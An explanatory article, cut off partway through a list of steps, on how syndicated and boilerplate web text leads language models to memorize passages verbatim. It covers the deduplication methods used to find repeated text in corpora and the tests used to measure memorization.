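# How syndicated and boilerplate text in web corpora drives verbatim memorization

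## What verbatim memorization is and which text the web repeats

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a long passage word for word because it was trained on that passage. Much of what models reproduce this way is text that appears many times on the web, such as news agency stories, software licences, legal notices and pages generated from templates.

In a made-up but ordinary case, the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, sends a short story from Mineola, New York, to local papers, and forty of them put it on their sites. Some keep the place name at the front, others replace it with "(AP)", and one cuts the last three paragraphs. A company then trains a language model on a large part of the public web. Months later, somebody types in the story's first two sentences, and the model prints the next paragraph exactly as the agency wrote it.

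Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found two items in a news corpus that differ only in their opening, where one has "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it included a 127-page exhibit. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, the exhibit shows GPT-4 reciting more of the paper's articles when given their opening sentences.

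The closest example linking repeated web text to memorization comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 articles that the central government had directed Chinese newspapers to print, and added 198,872 from an official study app. They found long stretches of this wording in over 3.1 million documents in a public training corpus, only 12% of which came from known government or news sites. They then gave five commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as common phrases from the general web.

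Those five models date from 2023 and 2024. The team has since repeated the test on 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Messing, a co-author, reports much higher rates. Some of that rise may come from the set-up. According to the team's page *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and a match anywhere in the answer counts. The test also accepts close matches, so its standard is a little looser than word-for-word recitation.

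### How a model comes to recite a passage

A language model handles text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" after "The dog barked at the". The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine these probabilities. Training a model means adjusting its weights.

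The adjustment works through a quantity called the training loss. For a passage of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually follows. Training changes the weights a little at a time so as to lower the loss. Each further copy of a passage in the corpus (the body of training text) brings another small change in favour of the same wording, and this is the simplest reason to expect copies to matter.

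Reciting a passage requires far better predictions than writing fluently does. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of one half, which would be high for normal prose. Its chance of producing the whole passage is $0.5^{50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. If the probability is 0.99 for each token, the chance is about 60%. A model predicts each token of a memorized passage with near certainty, including the names, figures and turns of phrase that a reader could not have guessed.

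A language model generates text from a prompt one token at a time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a passage appears in full as long as each correct token ranks first, even with a probability of only 0.4, but if another token ranks first at any step, the output departs from the passage. Repeated sampling can still pick the correct token at that step. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that randomized decoding has extracted more memorized text than greedy decoding. A finding that a model "did not recite" a passage therefore holds only for the prompts and decoding method tested.

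Memorizing a passage is different from outputting it. Memorization is a property of the trained weights, while extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage by prompting it. Extraction is evidence of memorization, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* explains (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), but a model can also memorize a passage that no user ever extracts. How much training text a model can output also differs from how much it tends to output. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that models output far less training text when prompted with everyday sentences than when prompted with the openings of training documents. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much as they did from those openings, and most of it was duplicated licences,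 code and templates.

The opposite mistake is to treat every match as memorization. The Stanford AI Lab post describes how Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appears in the training data, where the sequence occurs only once. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that sequence, produced the same words, so the text was predictable without having been memorized. This matters for boilerplate (standard wording that many documents reuse) because formulaic text is easy to continue. A fair test therefore also has to score comparable text that the model was not trained on.

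### News and press releases

News agencies such as AP and Reuters supply the same story to client papers and sites, and syndicates do the same with columns. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), which draws on historical American newspapers, describes how the wording changes along the way. Agency staff edit the story, one of about a hundred local AP bureaus may edit it again, and the local paper cuts it to fit the space. The resulting versions are near-duplicates, texts that match except for small differences.

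Many of the differences between copies of an agency story are at the top. Agency stories usually open with a dateline, which gives a city followed by the agency's name. In one popular fake-news corpus, the agency's name appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles, according to *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026). Client newspapers drop or change the dateline and write their own headlines. Some put a photo caption first. Lee and colleagues show a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia that begins on one site with a caption from a Jakarta motor show. The compilers of RealNews, a corpus of news pages, had tried to remove duplicates by comparing the first 100 characters of each article. A new caption or dateline changes those characters, so such copies stayed in.

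Agency copy is only part of the traffic. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a detector for near-copies over English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and labelled 150 of the pairs it found:

| Why the two articles match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same agency story | 52 |
| Papers of one owner sharing an article | 40 |
| Other licensed material, such as columns | 22 |
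| The same press release or statement | 8 |
| One site republishing another's article | 1 |
| Different stories that share boilerplate | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two authors checked a sample of them without seeing the drafts, so the proportions are rough. In the same study, 7,550 of the 12,243 groups of near-copies span just two outlets, and 165 span between 11 and 50. These groups come from a sample of only about 28% of the corpus, so the true groups are larger, but a story on forty sites is still unusually widely republished.

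Companies and ministries send the same press release to many news outlets, whose editors can paste in as much of it as they like without a licence. Releases also tend to end with a standard paragraph about the issuer, which appears in every release from that source and so accumulates more copies than any single announcement. When a newsroom rewrites a release or an agency story in its own words, it doesn't add to the number of verbatim copies, though readers may consider it the same story.

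### Licences, notices, contracts and footers

A programmer who releases code under the Apache License or the GNU General Public License normally puts a standard notice at the top of each file, so a project with a thousand files contributes a thousand copies. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that all four GPT-Neo models they tested, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights), completed both notices exactly.

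Copies of a licence notice have nearly the same wording, but programming languages mark comments with different characters, lines break in different places, and the year and name on the copyright line change. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an Apache header that occurs 5,526 times in the training corpus. The largest model continued it with the right words but added an extra pair of comment slashes, so its output failed the test.

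Terms of use and privacy notices spread because few site owners write their own. Most take the text from a generator, a lawyer's standard form or another website, then fill in the company's name, an address, a date and perhaps the governing law. Cookie notices vary even less because many owners keep the default wording of their consent tool. These notices are often exact duplicates, and all four GPT-Neo models could complete one of them too.

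Contract templates, such as a standard tenancy or confidentiality agreement, spread through form sites and public filings. Their long fixed clauses alternate with blanks for the parties, sums and dates, so two filled-in contracts can share whole pages without being identical documents. There is little direct evidence on the memorization of contracts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), an early study of GPT-2, groups memorized licences, terms of use and copyright notices together and has no category for contracts.

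Sites repeat footers, such as copyright lines, disclaimers, login prompts and hiring policies, on every page they publish. A footer gives an otherwise unique page a repeated ending, so counting copies of a whole passage can understate how often its ending appears. Carlini and colleagues found a recited passage from a consulting firm's site that occurs only three times in the corpus. It opens with the firm's name and continues into the equal-opportunity statement that many American employers use. The model had to supply that statement, which is among the most common paragraphs on the web.

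Footers and other shared text also cause false matches between unrelated stories. In all 27 false matches that Metales and colleagues labelled, the stories looked alike because they shared material such as paywall text or a report template.

### Listing pages and repeated crawls

Programs generate a large share of the web's repeated text. A travel site, for example, may publish a page for every route in a table, using the same paragraph each time and changing only the cities, months and number of flights. Lee and colleagues found such pages for flights, parking spaces, hospital prices and film listings in C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages. They also found a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations that occurs 61,036 times.

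The spacing of a template's slots determines which tools can detect the repetition. The exact-match tool looks for shared stretches of at least 50 tokens. The parking template has about 45 uninterrupted words between the service name and the restaurant name, which is enough for a match once punctuation is counted. The longest unbroken stretch in the flight template is about a dozen words, so the tool misses two pages that any reader would call the same. Detecting such pages requires a method that compares the overall overlap between documents and tolerates small gaps. But that method can miss a licence notice shared by two long, otherwise different files, because the notice barely raises their overall similarity.

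Collecting web data creates duplicates beyond those that publishers make. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that gathers web pages repeatedly, so a page that stays online for years can enter many of its crawls. FineWeb, which covers crawls from 2013 to 2025, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) drew 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. By their count, only 58 million would remain after deduplication (the removal of repeated documents or passages) across the whole collection.

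Repeated crawling multiplies the copies that syndication creates. If forty sites carry a story and the crawler visits each site five times, the raw archive holds two hundred copies. Keeping one copy per web address still leaves forty, or more when publishers serve the same page under several addresses. For example, Lee and colleagues list both a "dev" and an "ftp" version of one film site among the hosts with the highest share of near-duplicates in RealNews.

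### The claim in two parts

The usual claim is that models memorize repeated text more often than other text, and that the repetition is the cause.

Repeated text may be memorized partly for reasons other than repetition. Much of it is formulaic, and the Stanford researchers found that models more readily memorize sequences they already predict well. A licence notice might therefore be easy to memorize because its wording is formulaic, and the number of copies might matter less than it seems. Comparing common passages with rare ones cannot separate these effects. That requires an experiment that changes the number of copies but not the wording, either by adding copies of a chosen passage during training or by removing copies and training again. The Stanford group added copies and found that the model memorized a passage only after a fair number of repetitions, which is early evidence that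 repetition itself contributes to memorization.

The answer also depends on what counts as memorizing. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a model's performance on a document changes when that document is left out of the training data. By this measure, a template with thousands of near-copies scores low, because leaving out one copy leaves the others in place. The claim therefore has to concern all the copies together, and whether a model would still recite the wording if the corpus contained it once or not at all. Xiong and colleagues list as an open question whether the effect of duplication differs between kinds of text, such as code and prose.

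## How to find repeated text in a training corpus

The fastest way to find repeated documents is to compute a hash of each one, a short number that depends on its whole text, and keep one document per hash. Identical documents have identical hashes, but changing one comma almost always changes the hash, so this step finds only exact copies of whole documents and misses a news agency story republished with a new headline.

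Finding repeated text means comparing texts, and a corpus has too many pairs to compare directly. C4, with about 365 million documents, has some 67 million billion pairs. Lee and colleagues used two methods that avoid comparing every pair. Exact substring search finds long runs of tokens that occur more than once anywhere in the corpus. MinHash finds pairs of documents whose overall wording is mostly the same.

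### Exact substring search

Substring search relies on a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end, so "banana" has six of them, from the whole word down to the final "a". The suffix array lists their starting positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes:

| Starting position | Suffix | Beginning shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | |
| 4 | ana | a |
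| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

The suffix array for "banana" is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3, which are the starting positions of its suffixes in alphabetical order. This order puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so a repeated string always appears as the shared beginning of two neighbours. The longest repeat here is "ana", which starts at positions 2 and 4.

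For a corpus, the procedure has four steps:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
2. Build the suffix array of that sequence.
3. Go down the array once, comparing each entry with the next.
4. Record every pair of neighbours that begin with the same 50 tokens or more.

A passage with forty copies takes up forty consecutive entries in the suffix array, so the pass that finds repeats can also count them. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the corpus. On a machine with 96 processor cores, Lee and colleagues built the array for C4 in under 12 hours and then removed the repeats in less than an hour. Storage is a bigger problem than time, since 350 GB of text needed an array of 1.5 TB.

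The 50-token minimum is deliberately cautious. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in any large corpus, but longer ones are much rarer. Lee and colleagues read a number of 25-token matches, found no false positives, and doubled the length to be safe. A shorter minimum might therefore be reasonable for finding one-sentence boilerplate.

### MinHash

MinHash compares documents as sets of 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words. The seven words "the cat sat on the mat today" contain three 5-grams. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with 5-gram sets $A$ and $B$ is the share of all their distinct 5-grams that occur in both:

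$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. MinHash estimates it from a short signature of each document, as follows:

1. Apply a hash function to every 5-gram in the document and keep only the smallest value.
2. Repeat this with many different hash functions. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, so each signature has 9,000 values.
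3. Divide the signature into $r = 450$ buckets of $b = 20$ values each.
4. Flag two documents as a possible match if all 20 values agree in at least one bucket.

The signature works because a hash function puts the 5-grams in an essentially random order. Any 5-gram in the two documents is equally likely to come first, and the two smallest values agree when the one that comes first belongs to both documents. The chance of this is the Jaccard similarity $s$. All 20 values in a bucket agree with probability $s^{20}$, and the chance of a match in at least one of the 450 buckets is

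$$1-(1-s^b)^r = 1-(1-s^{20})^{450}.$$

Nobody has to compare the signatures pair by pair. Sorting the documents by the contents of each bucket brings the matching ones together.

Lee and colleagues then checked each flagged pair. They computed its actual Jaccard similarity and, if that was above 0.8, its edit similarity, which is

$$1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer document}}.$$

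The edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. Pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8 count as near-duplicates. A final step puts any two documents connected by a chain of matches in the same cluster.

This sequence is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that hashes whole documents, uses MinHash to find candidate near-duplicate pairs, and then filters those pairs by edit distance. Other pipelines have replaced parts of it. *DataComp-LM* (2024) used a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen that sometimes flags new text as already seen.

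### What each method misses

Suppose two newspaper sites print the same agency story, which gives both pages the same unbroken block of 600 5-grams. Each site adds 200 5-grams of its own in a headline, a caption, a local paragraph and a footer. The pages share 600 of 1,000 distinct 5-grams, so their similarity is 0.6. With the settings above, MinHash flags the pair only about 1.6% of the time, compared with about 30% at a similarity of 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. Even if MinHash flags the pair, the check on actual similarity rejects it. Substring search finds the story easily because the two pages share a run of 604 words.

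Ordinary newspaper cuts are enough to cause this problem. To imitate a client newspaper's edits, Metales and colleagues removed the dateline, agency credit and first line, then cut the last 30% of the article. Such a reprint keeps at most about 70% of the original's 5-grams, so its similarity to the original is at most about 0.7, even if the newspaper adds nothing.

Templates can reverse the result, so that MinHash finds duplicates that an exact search misses. For example, a travel site might have 100-word pages that differ only in two place names, at words 34 and 67. The longest identical run is 33 words, or perhaps 44 tokens, so a search for 50-token matches finds nothing. Each changed name alters the five 5-grams that include it, so any two pages share 86 of their 96 5-grams, which gives a similarity of 86/106, or 0.81. MinHash flags almost every such pair, and their edit similarity is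 0.98.

A third place name, with the three spaced evenly, lowers the pair's similarity to 0.73, below the 0.8 threshold. Neither method then finds pages that a reader would call the same. This may be common with web templates, which often have a slot in every sentence.

The flight pages that Lee and colleagues print as an example of near-duplicates have a similarity of only 0.29 when the printed text is split at spaces (19 shared 5-grams out of 66). Either the full pages share more text than the printed excerpts do, or the software split the text differently from the published description. Anyone who reuses these settings should first test them on a few pairs that ought to match.

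One remedy is a lower threshold. *Zyda* (2024) compares thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4 on a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. At 0.8, most matched documents looked very similar, while at 0.4, duplicates in different formats began to appear. A threshold of 0.4 would include the agency story, but it raises the risk of matching pages that share only boilerplate.

The bucket settings matter as well. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) kept the 9,000 hashes, but many later teams use far fewer to save computation. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives settings that amount to 286, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used 64. The formula gives these chances of flagging a pair:

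| Source of settings | Buckets × values | Similarity 0.6 | Similarity 0.7 | Similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | 1.6% | 30% | 99.5% |
| Penedo and colleagues | 14 × 8 | 21% | 56% | 92% |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 9% | 41% | 90% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 8 × 8 | 13% | 38% | 77% |

Using fewer hashes makes the cut-off less sharp. Penedo and colleagues treat every flagged pair as duplicates without checking further, so they catch about a fifth of agency pairs like the one above, but they miss 8% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. The Olmo team checks the actual similarity of flagged pairs, which rules out most of the looser matches.

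No choice of buckets helps MinHash find partial overlaps, such as a licence notice inside a long file. In the Polish corpus, MinHash removed 418 of 298,102 documents, only 0.225% of the bytes. The team then checked a sample of 2,944 documents and found that in 180 of them, about 6%, at least half the text also occurred elsewhere in the corpus. The MinHash figure alone would therefore have understated the repetition.

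The Olmo team also adapted substring search to tolerate gaps. Its version finds repeated runs of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English. If a stretch of text begins and ends with such runs, and they cover at least 80% of it, the software removes the whole stretch, including the short unique pieces between them. This works for long notices in which only a name or year changes, but not for the travel pages, whose runs of fixed text are too short.

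Clustering can group pages that have little in common. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C are very different, and widespread boilerplate can join huge numbers of pages this way. The Olmo team therefore rechecks similarities within each cluster, using a stricter version of MinHash for clusters of 500 documents or more. This seems to be less of a problem for news. Metales and colleagues found 4,974 groups of three or more linked articles, and 98% of the articles in them were direct near-copies of the earliest one in their group. Only 5% of the groups contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6.

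### How much repetition corpora contain

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four English corpora:

| Corpus | Contents | Documents that are near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated 50-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Cleaned web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

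News contains an unusual amount of duplicate text by either measure. Nearly a fifth of the tokens in RealNews are in passages that occur at least twice, although its compilers had already tried to remove duplicates. Some of this duplication comes from sites that collect articles from elsewhere. One such site, product-reviews.net, contributed 73,403 articles, 92% of which were near-duplicates.

Document length affects the choice of method. About 90% of LM1B entries have fewer than 50 tokens, so a search for repeated 50-token substrings cannot match them even when they are identical. In this corpus, MinHash found the two Mineola items with different datelines. The methods overlap more in C4, where about 77% of the documents that MinHash removed also contained a repeated 50-token run.

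Most clusters of repeated pages in C4 are small, but a few are very large. About 1.8 million clusters have only two pages, while 280 have more than 5,000 and the largest has 250,933. The most repeated passages are commercial filler. The wedding sentence has the most copies, at 61,036, and a notice about downloading a wallpaper image occurs 40,340 times.

The wedding sentence also appears 61 times in C4's validation set, the held-out text that developers use to measure how well a model predicts new material. In that set, 4.6% of documents have a near-duplicate in the training data, compared with 14.35% in RealNews's validation set. This overlap also affects memorization tests, because held-out text is a fair comparison only if the model has not seen a copy of it.

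Removing duplicate documents leaves most repeated passages in place. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) used suffix arrays to count every 400-character sequence in C4 and OpenWebText, another web corpus. The compilers of both had already removed duplicate documents, but each corpus still contained millions of sequences that occurred 10 or more times, and some occurred tens of thousands of times.

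Newer corpora draw on many more crawls, and most of the duplication measured in them comes from crawling the same pages repeatedly. The filtered text behind FineWeb came to about 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained. Removing them across all snapshots left 4 trillion, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. They published the version deduplicated within each snapshot.

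The Olmo report gives the most detailed recent breakdown, for a corpus called Dolma 3 that starts from 104 crawls. Its filtered pool held 38.7 billion web documents:

| Step | What the step removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing whole documents | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash | 23% of the remaining documents | 9.8 billion |
| Substring search with gaps | 14% of the remaining bytes | 9.7 billion |

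About two thirds of the exact duplication in the top row (43 of the 67 percentage points) came from pages that appeared again in another crawl. The other 24 points were exact copies within a single crawl.

The lower two figures are probably well below the true amount of repetition. To make the computation manageable, the team split the corpus into 32 parts for MinHash and looked for near-duplicates only within each part. If documents are split at random, forty slightly different versions of an agency story would land in about 23 of the parts, and MinHash would leave one version in each. The substring search, which used 56 or 57 parts, has the same limitation.

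Duplication rates vary widely among smaller corpora. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that MinHash removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 Somali web documents, or 10.6%. By a similar measure, the Polish collection of old books and newspapers has almost no duplicates. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of the news articles in their sample to a near-copy at another outlet, a higher rate than for RealNews even though it excludes copies within a single site. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on the threshold, the unit of counting and what the compilers had already removed.

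A growing corpus needs a method that can check each new crawl without reprocessing the old ones. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) describe an open-source tool that stores the bucket contents of earlier documents on disk and checks each new batch against them. In a test with precomputed bucket contents, the tool indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, using 128 bytes per document. Their company, Zyphra, has run it on more than 30 billion documents. The tool skips clustering because common boilerplate would create very large groups.

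### Searching trillions of tokens for a passage

Someone who already has a passage in mind can use a search index to find how often and where it occurs in the corpus, without having to find all the other repeated text.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine of this kind, again based on suffix arrays. All copies of a phrase stand next to each other in the array, so the software only has to find the first and last and subtract their positions. The paper's indexes cover C4, the Pile, RedPajama and the 3-trillion-token corpus Dolma. Counting a phrase in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or tens of terabytes for the largest corpora.

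Two successors deal with size and with wording:

- Xu, Liu and Choi (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use a compressed structure called an FM-index, which takes up only 44% as much space as the text itself. That is about 7% of the size of a standard suffix-array index. The tool finds exact matches and has a public web page for searches.
- Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, also allow for words that someone has replaced, inserted or left out. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these looser searches finished within 0.28 seconds. Exact lookups were about 33 times as fast as with infini-gram.

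The looser search should help with templates, where an exact query fails if it includes a slot. But it scores replacements by similarity in meaning, and "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Its hits therefore include paraphrases and related phrases, so a person has to read them before counting them as copies.

Other tools start from a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one that finds every stretch of a model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data, extending each match as far as possible. Barmina and colleagues wrote an open version that handles large batches and ran about 19 times as fast on Dolma 3. Building the index for that corpus took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 TB of disk space, so most people will want to use an existing one.

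Even with an exact search, the count for a single phrase can be a poor measure of how often a passage is repeated. The opening of an agency story may occur five times and its third paragraph forty times, because sites changed the opening. Searching for several phrases of 20 to 50 tokens from different parts of the passage is safer, leaving out datelines, names and dates. Line breaks and comment marks can also split a match. In an index of tokens, a search can also miss matches because the same word may become a different token depending on what comes before it. Barmina and colleagues looked up each test sentence with both possible versions of its first word.

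The count must also come from the text the model was trained on. The Olmo team removed duplicates from its pool, then included the web pages it rated highest up to about seven times each in the training data. A passage that occurs once in the cleaned pool may therefore have appeared seven times in training. The training data for most commercial models is not public, and a count from an open corpus such as FineWeb shows only how common the passage is on the web.

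## How to test whether a model has memorized a passage

The simplest test needs only the passage and a way to prompt the model. The tester splits the passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether the output matches the second part (the suffix). More informative tests need the model's token probabilities, text the model has never seen, or the means to train new models.

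### The prefix test

Carlini and colleagues gave the definition that most later work uses. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains a $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model outputs exactly $s$ when given $p$ under greedy decoding. They used 50-token suffixes, which average 127 characters (about 25 words) in the Pile, the training corpus for the GPT-Neo models.

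Prefix length strongly affects the result. In a sample weighted towards long and repeated passages, the largest GPT-Neo model, from 2021, completed 33% of suffixes after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Failure with a short prefix is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the passage, so testers should try several lengths.

Repeated text causes another problem, because the same prefix can have several continuations in the corpus. A copyright notice, for example, may come before a different program in every file. The model can then recite one of the other continuations and fail the test. Carlini and colleagues found considerably more memorization when they accepted any output that occurred somewhere in the training set. They did this only as a side experiment because the search took so much computation, but indexes of some open corpora now make it more practical.

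### The probability of a whole passage

Greedy decoding gives a yes or no for each passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate how likely the model is to produce the suffix when it samples. For a suffix of $T$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, this is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens:

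$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

A tester can check for memorization by running the model once over the whole passage and reading the probability of each correct next token, without generating any text. This requires access to the probabilities, which are available for models with public weights but often not through commercial chat services.

Suppose a 50-token stretch of an agency story contains the words "said Tuesday", and many client papers printed "said on Tuesday". The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 at 49 positions, but only 0.4 at "Tuesday", where "on" gets 0.5. Greedy decoding picks "on" and the prefix test fails. The probability of the exact suffix is nevertheless

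$$0.98^{49} \times 0.4 \approx 0.149,$$

so the model prints the agency's wording about once in every seven samples.

The chance that a suffix doesn't appear in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p_z)^n$. To see it at least once with probability $c$, a tester therefore needs

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

samples. For the agency story and $c = 0.95$, that is 19 samples. A suffix with a probability of 0.001 needs about 3,000.

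Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023. Each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix was the model's most likely next token. The 37th was its second most likely, and the rest were again the most likely once the 37th was in place. Greedy decoding therefore failed to reproduce the passage, although sampling would produce it 16.2% of the time.

Greedy decoding can miss many passages that sampling would extract. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling could extract up to 9.04%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B reproduced more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of attempts.

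With enough attempts, a model might also produce an email it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 unseen emails from another collection. Of these, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 500,000 samples, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

Testers also have to choose the minimum probability of generating a passage that counts as memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* sets it at 0.1%, or one success in a thousand prompts. Even this minimum requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token across the 50 tokens.

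### Allowing for small differences

An exact-match test misses obvious copies with small differences, such as the Apache license header with an extra pair of comment slashes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a 50-token output as a match if it is within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the true suffix.

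The probability of a near-verbatim match is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable outputs, and there are far too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing just two of the 50 gives over a trillion possibilities. Estimating a probability of 0.001 reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 samples per passage. Their method adds up only the most likely outputs:

1. Extend the prefix by each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
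2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations so far and extend each of them in the same way.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, and keep all 800 from the last step.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

The total can be too low, because the search may drop an acceptable output along the way, but it can't be too high. It costs about as much as 20 samples. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the share that counted as extracted was:

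| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The least strict test finds about four times as much memorization as the strictest. It is still selective, since the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained.

In a template, a name or date can fit in five tokens, so a model that fills in a notice with the wrong name could still pass. If these details matter, as they do for privacy, the tester should score them separately from the fixed wording.

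### Generating text without a prompt

The tests above only cover passages that somebody has chosen. To find out what a model recites without being given a passage, a tester can have it generate many texts from only its start-of-document marker, then look up every 50-token stretch of the output in an index of the training corpus. This method requires access to the corpus.

Unprompted generation also misses most of what a model has memorized. The early study of GPT-2 identified about 600 memorized examples from a 40 GB corpus. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, with prefixes and estimated that it had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. The differences between the models and corpora are far too small to explain the gap. Unprompted generation is therefore a good way to find the boilerplate a model recites most readily, but it cannot reliably show that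 the model has not memorized a particular news story.

### Counting predictable text as memorized

The most serious weakness of these tests is that predictable text, like the list of medical abbreviations that Pythia completed, can pass any of them even if the model hasn't memorized it. The GPT-2 study found this problem with outputs such as the numbers from 1 to 100 and a single repeated phrase. Templates and stock phrases are less obvious cases. A model trained on many travel pages can continue a sentence about the cheapest month to fly without having memorized the page it came from, and over ten tokens its wording may well match exactly.

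One check is to give the same prompts to a model with different training data. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, which completed about 6% of their test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. This check is weaker for boilerplate such as the Apache licence notice, because the other model was probably trained on the same text and both may have memorized it.

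Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, show that a memorization test can mislead badly without a comparison to passages outside the training data. They asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data exactly, but it also reproduced 70.6% of passages that were not in its training data.

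They found the same problem in a published method that searches for a short prompt to make the model output a given sentence. With a slightly relaxed criterion, the method succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model they used, Llama 2 13B, was trained. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this test can't show it.

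### The matched comparison

The remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a procedure with a known error rate:

1. Collect $N$ controls, which are unseen passages of the same kind, format and length as the passages under test. Text from after the end of the model's training data is the usual source.
2. Fix the prefix length, suffix length, decoding method and score before looking at any results.
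3. Choose a false-positive rate $\alpha$, the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly flag as memorized.
4. Score the controls and sort them from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score in place $K = \lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
5. Score each passage under test in the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold.

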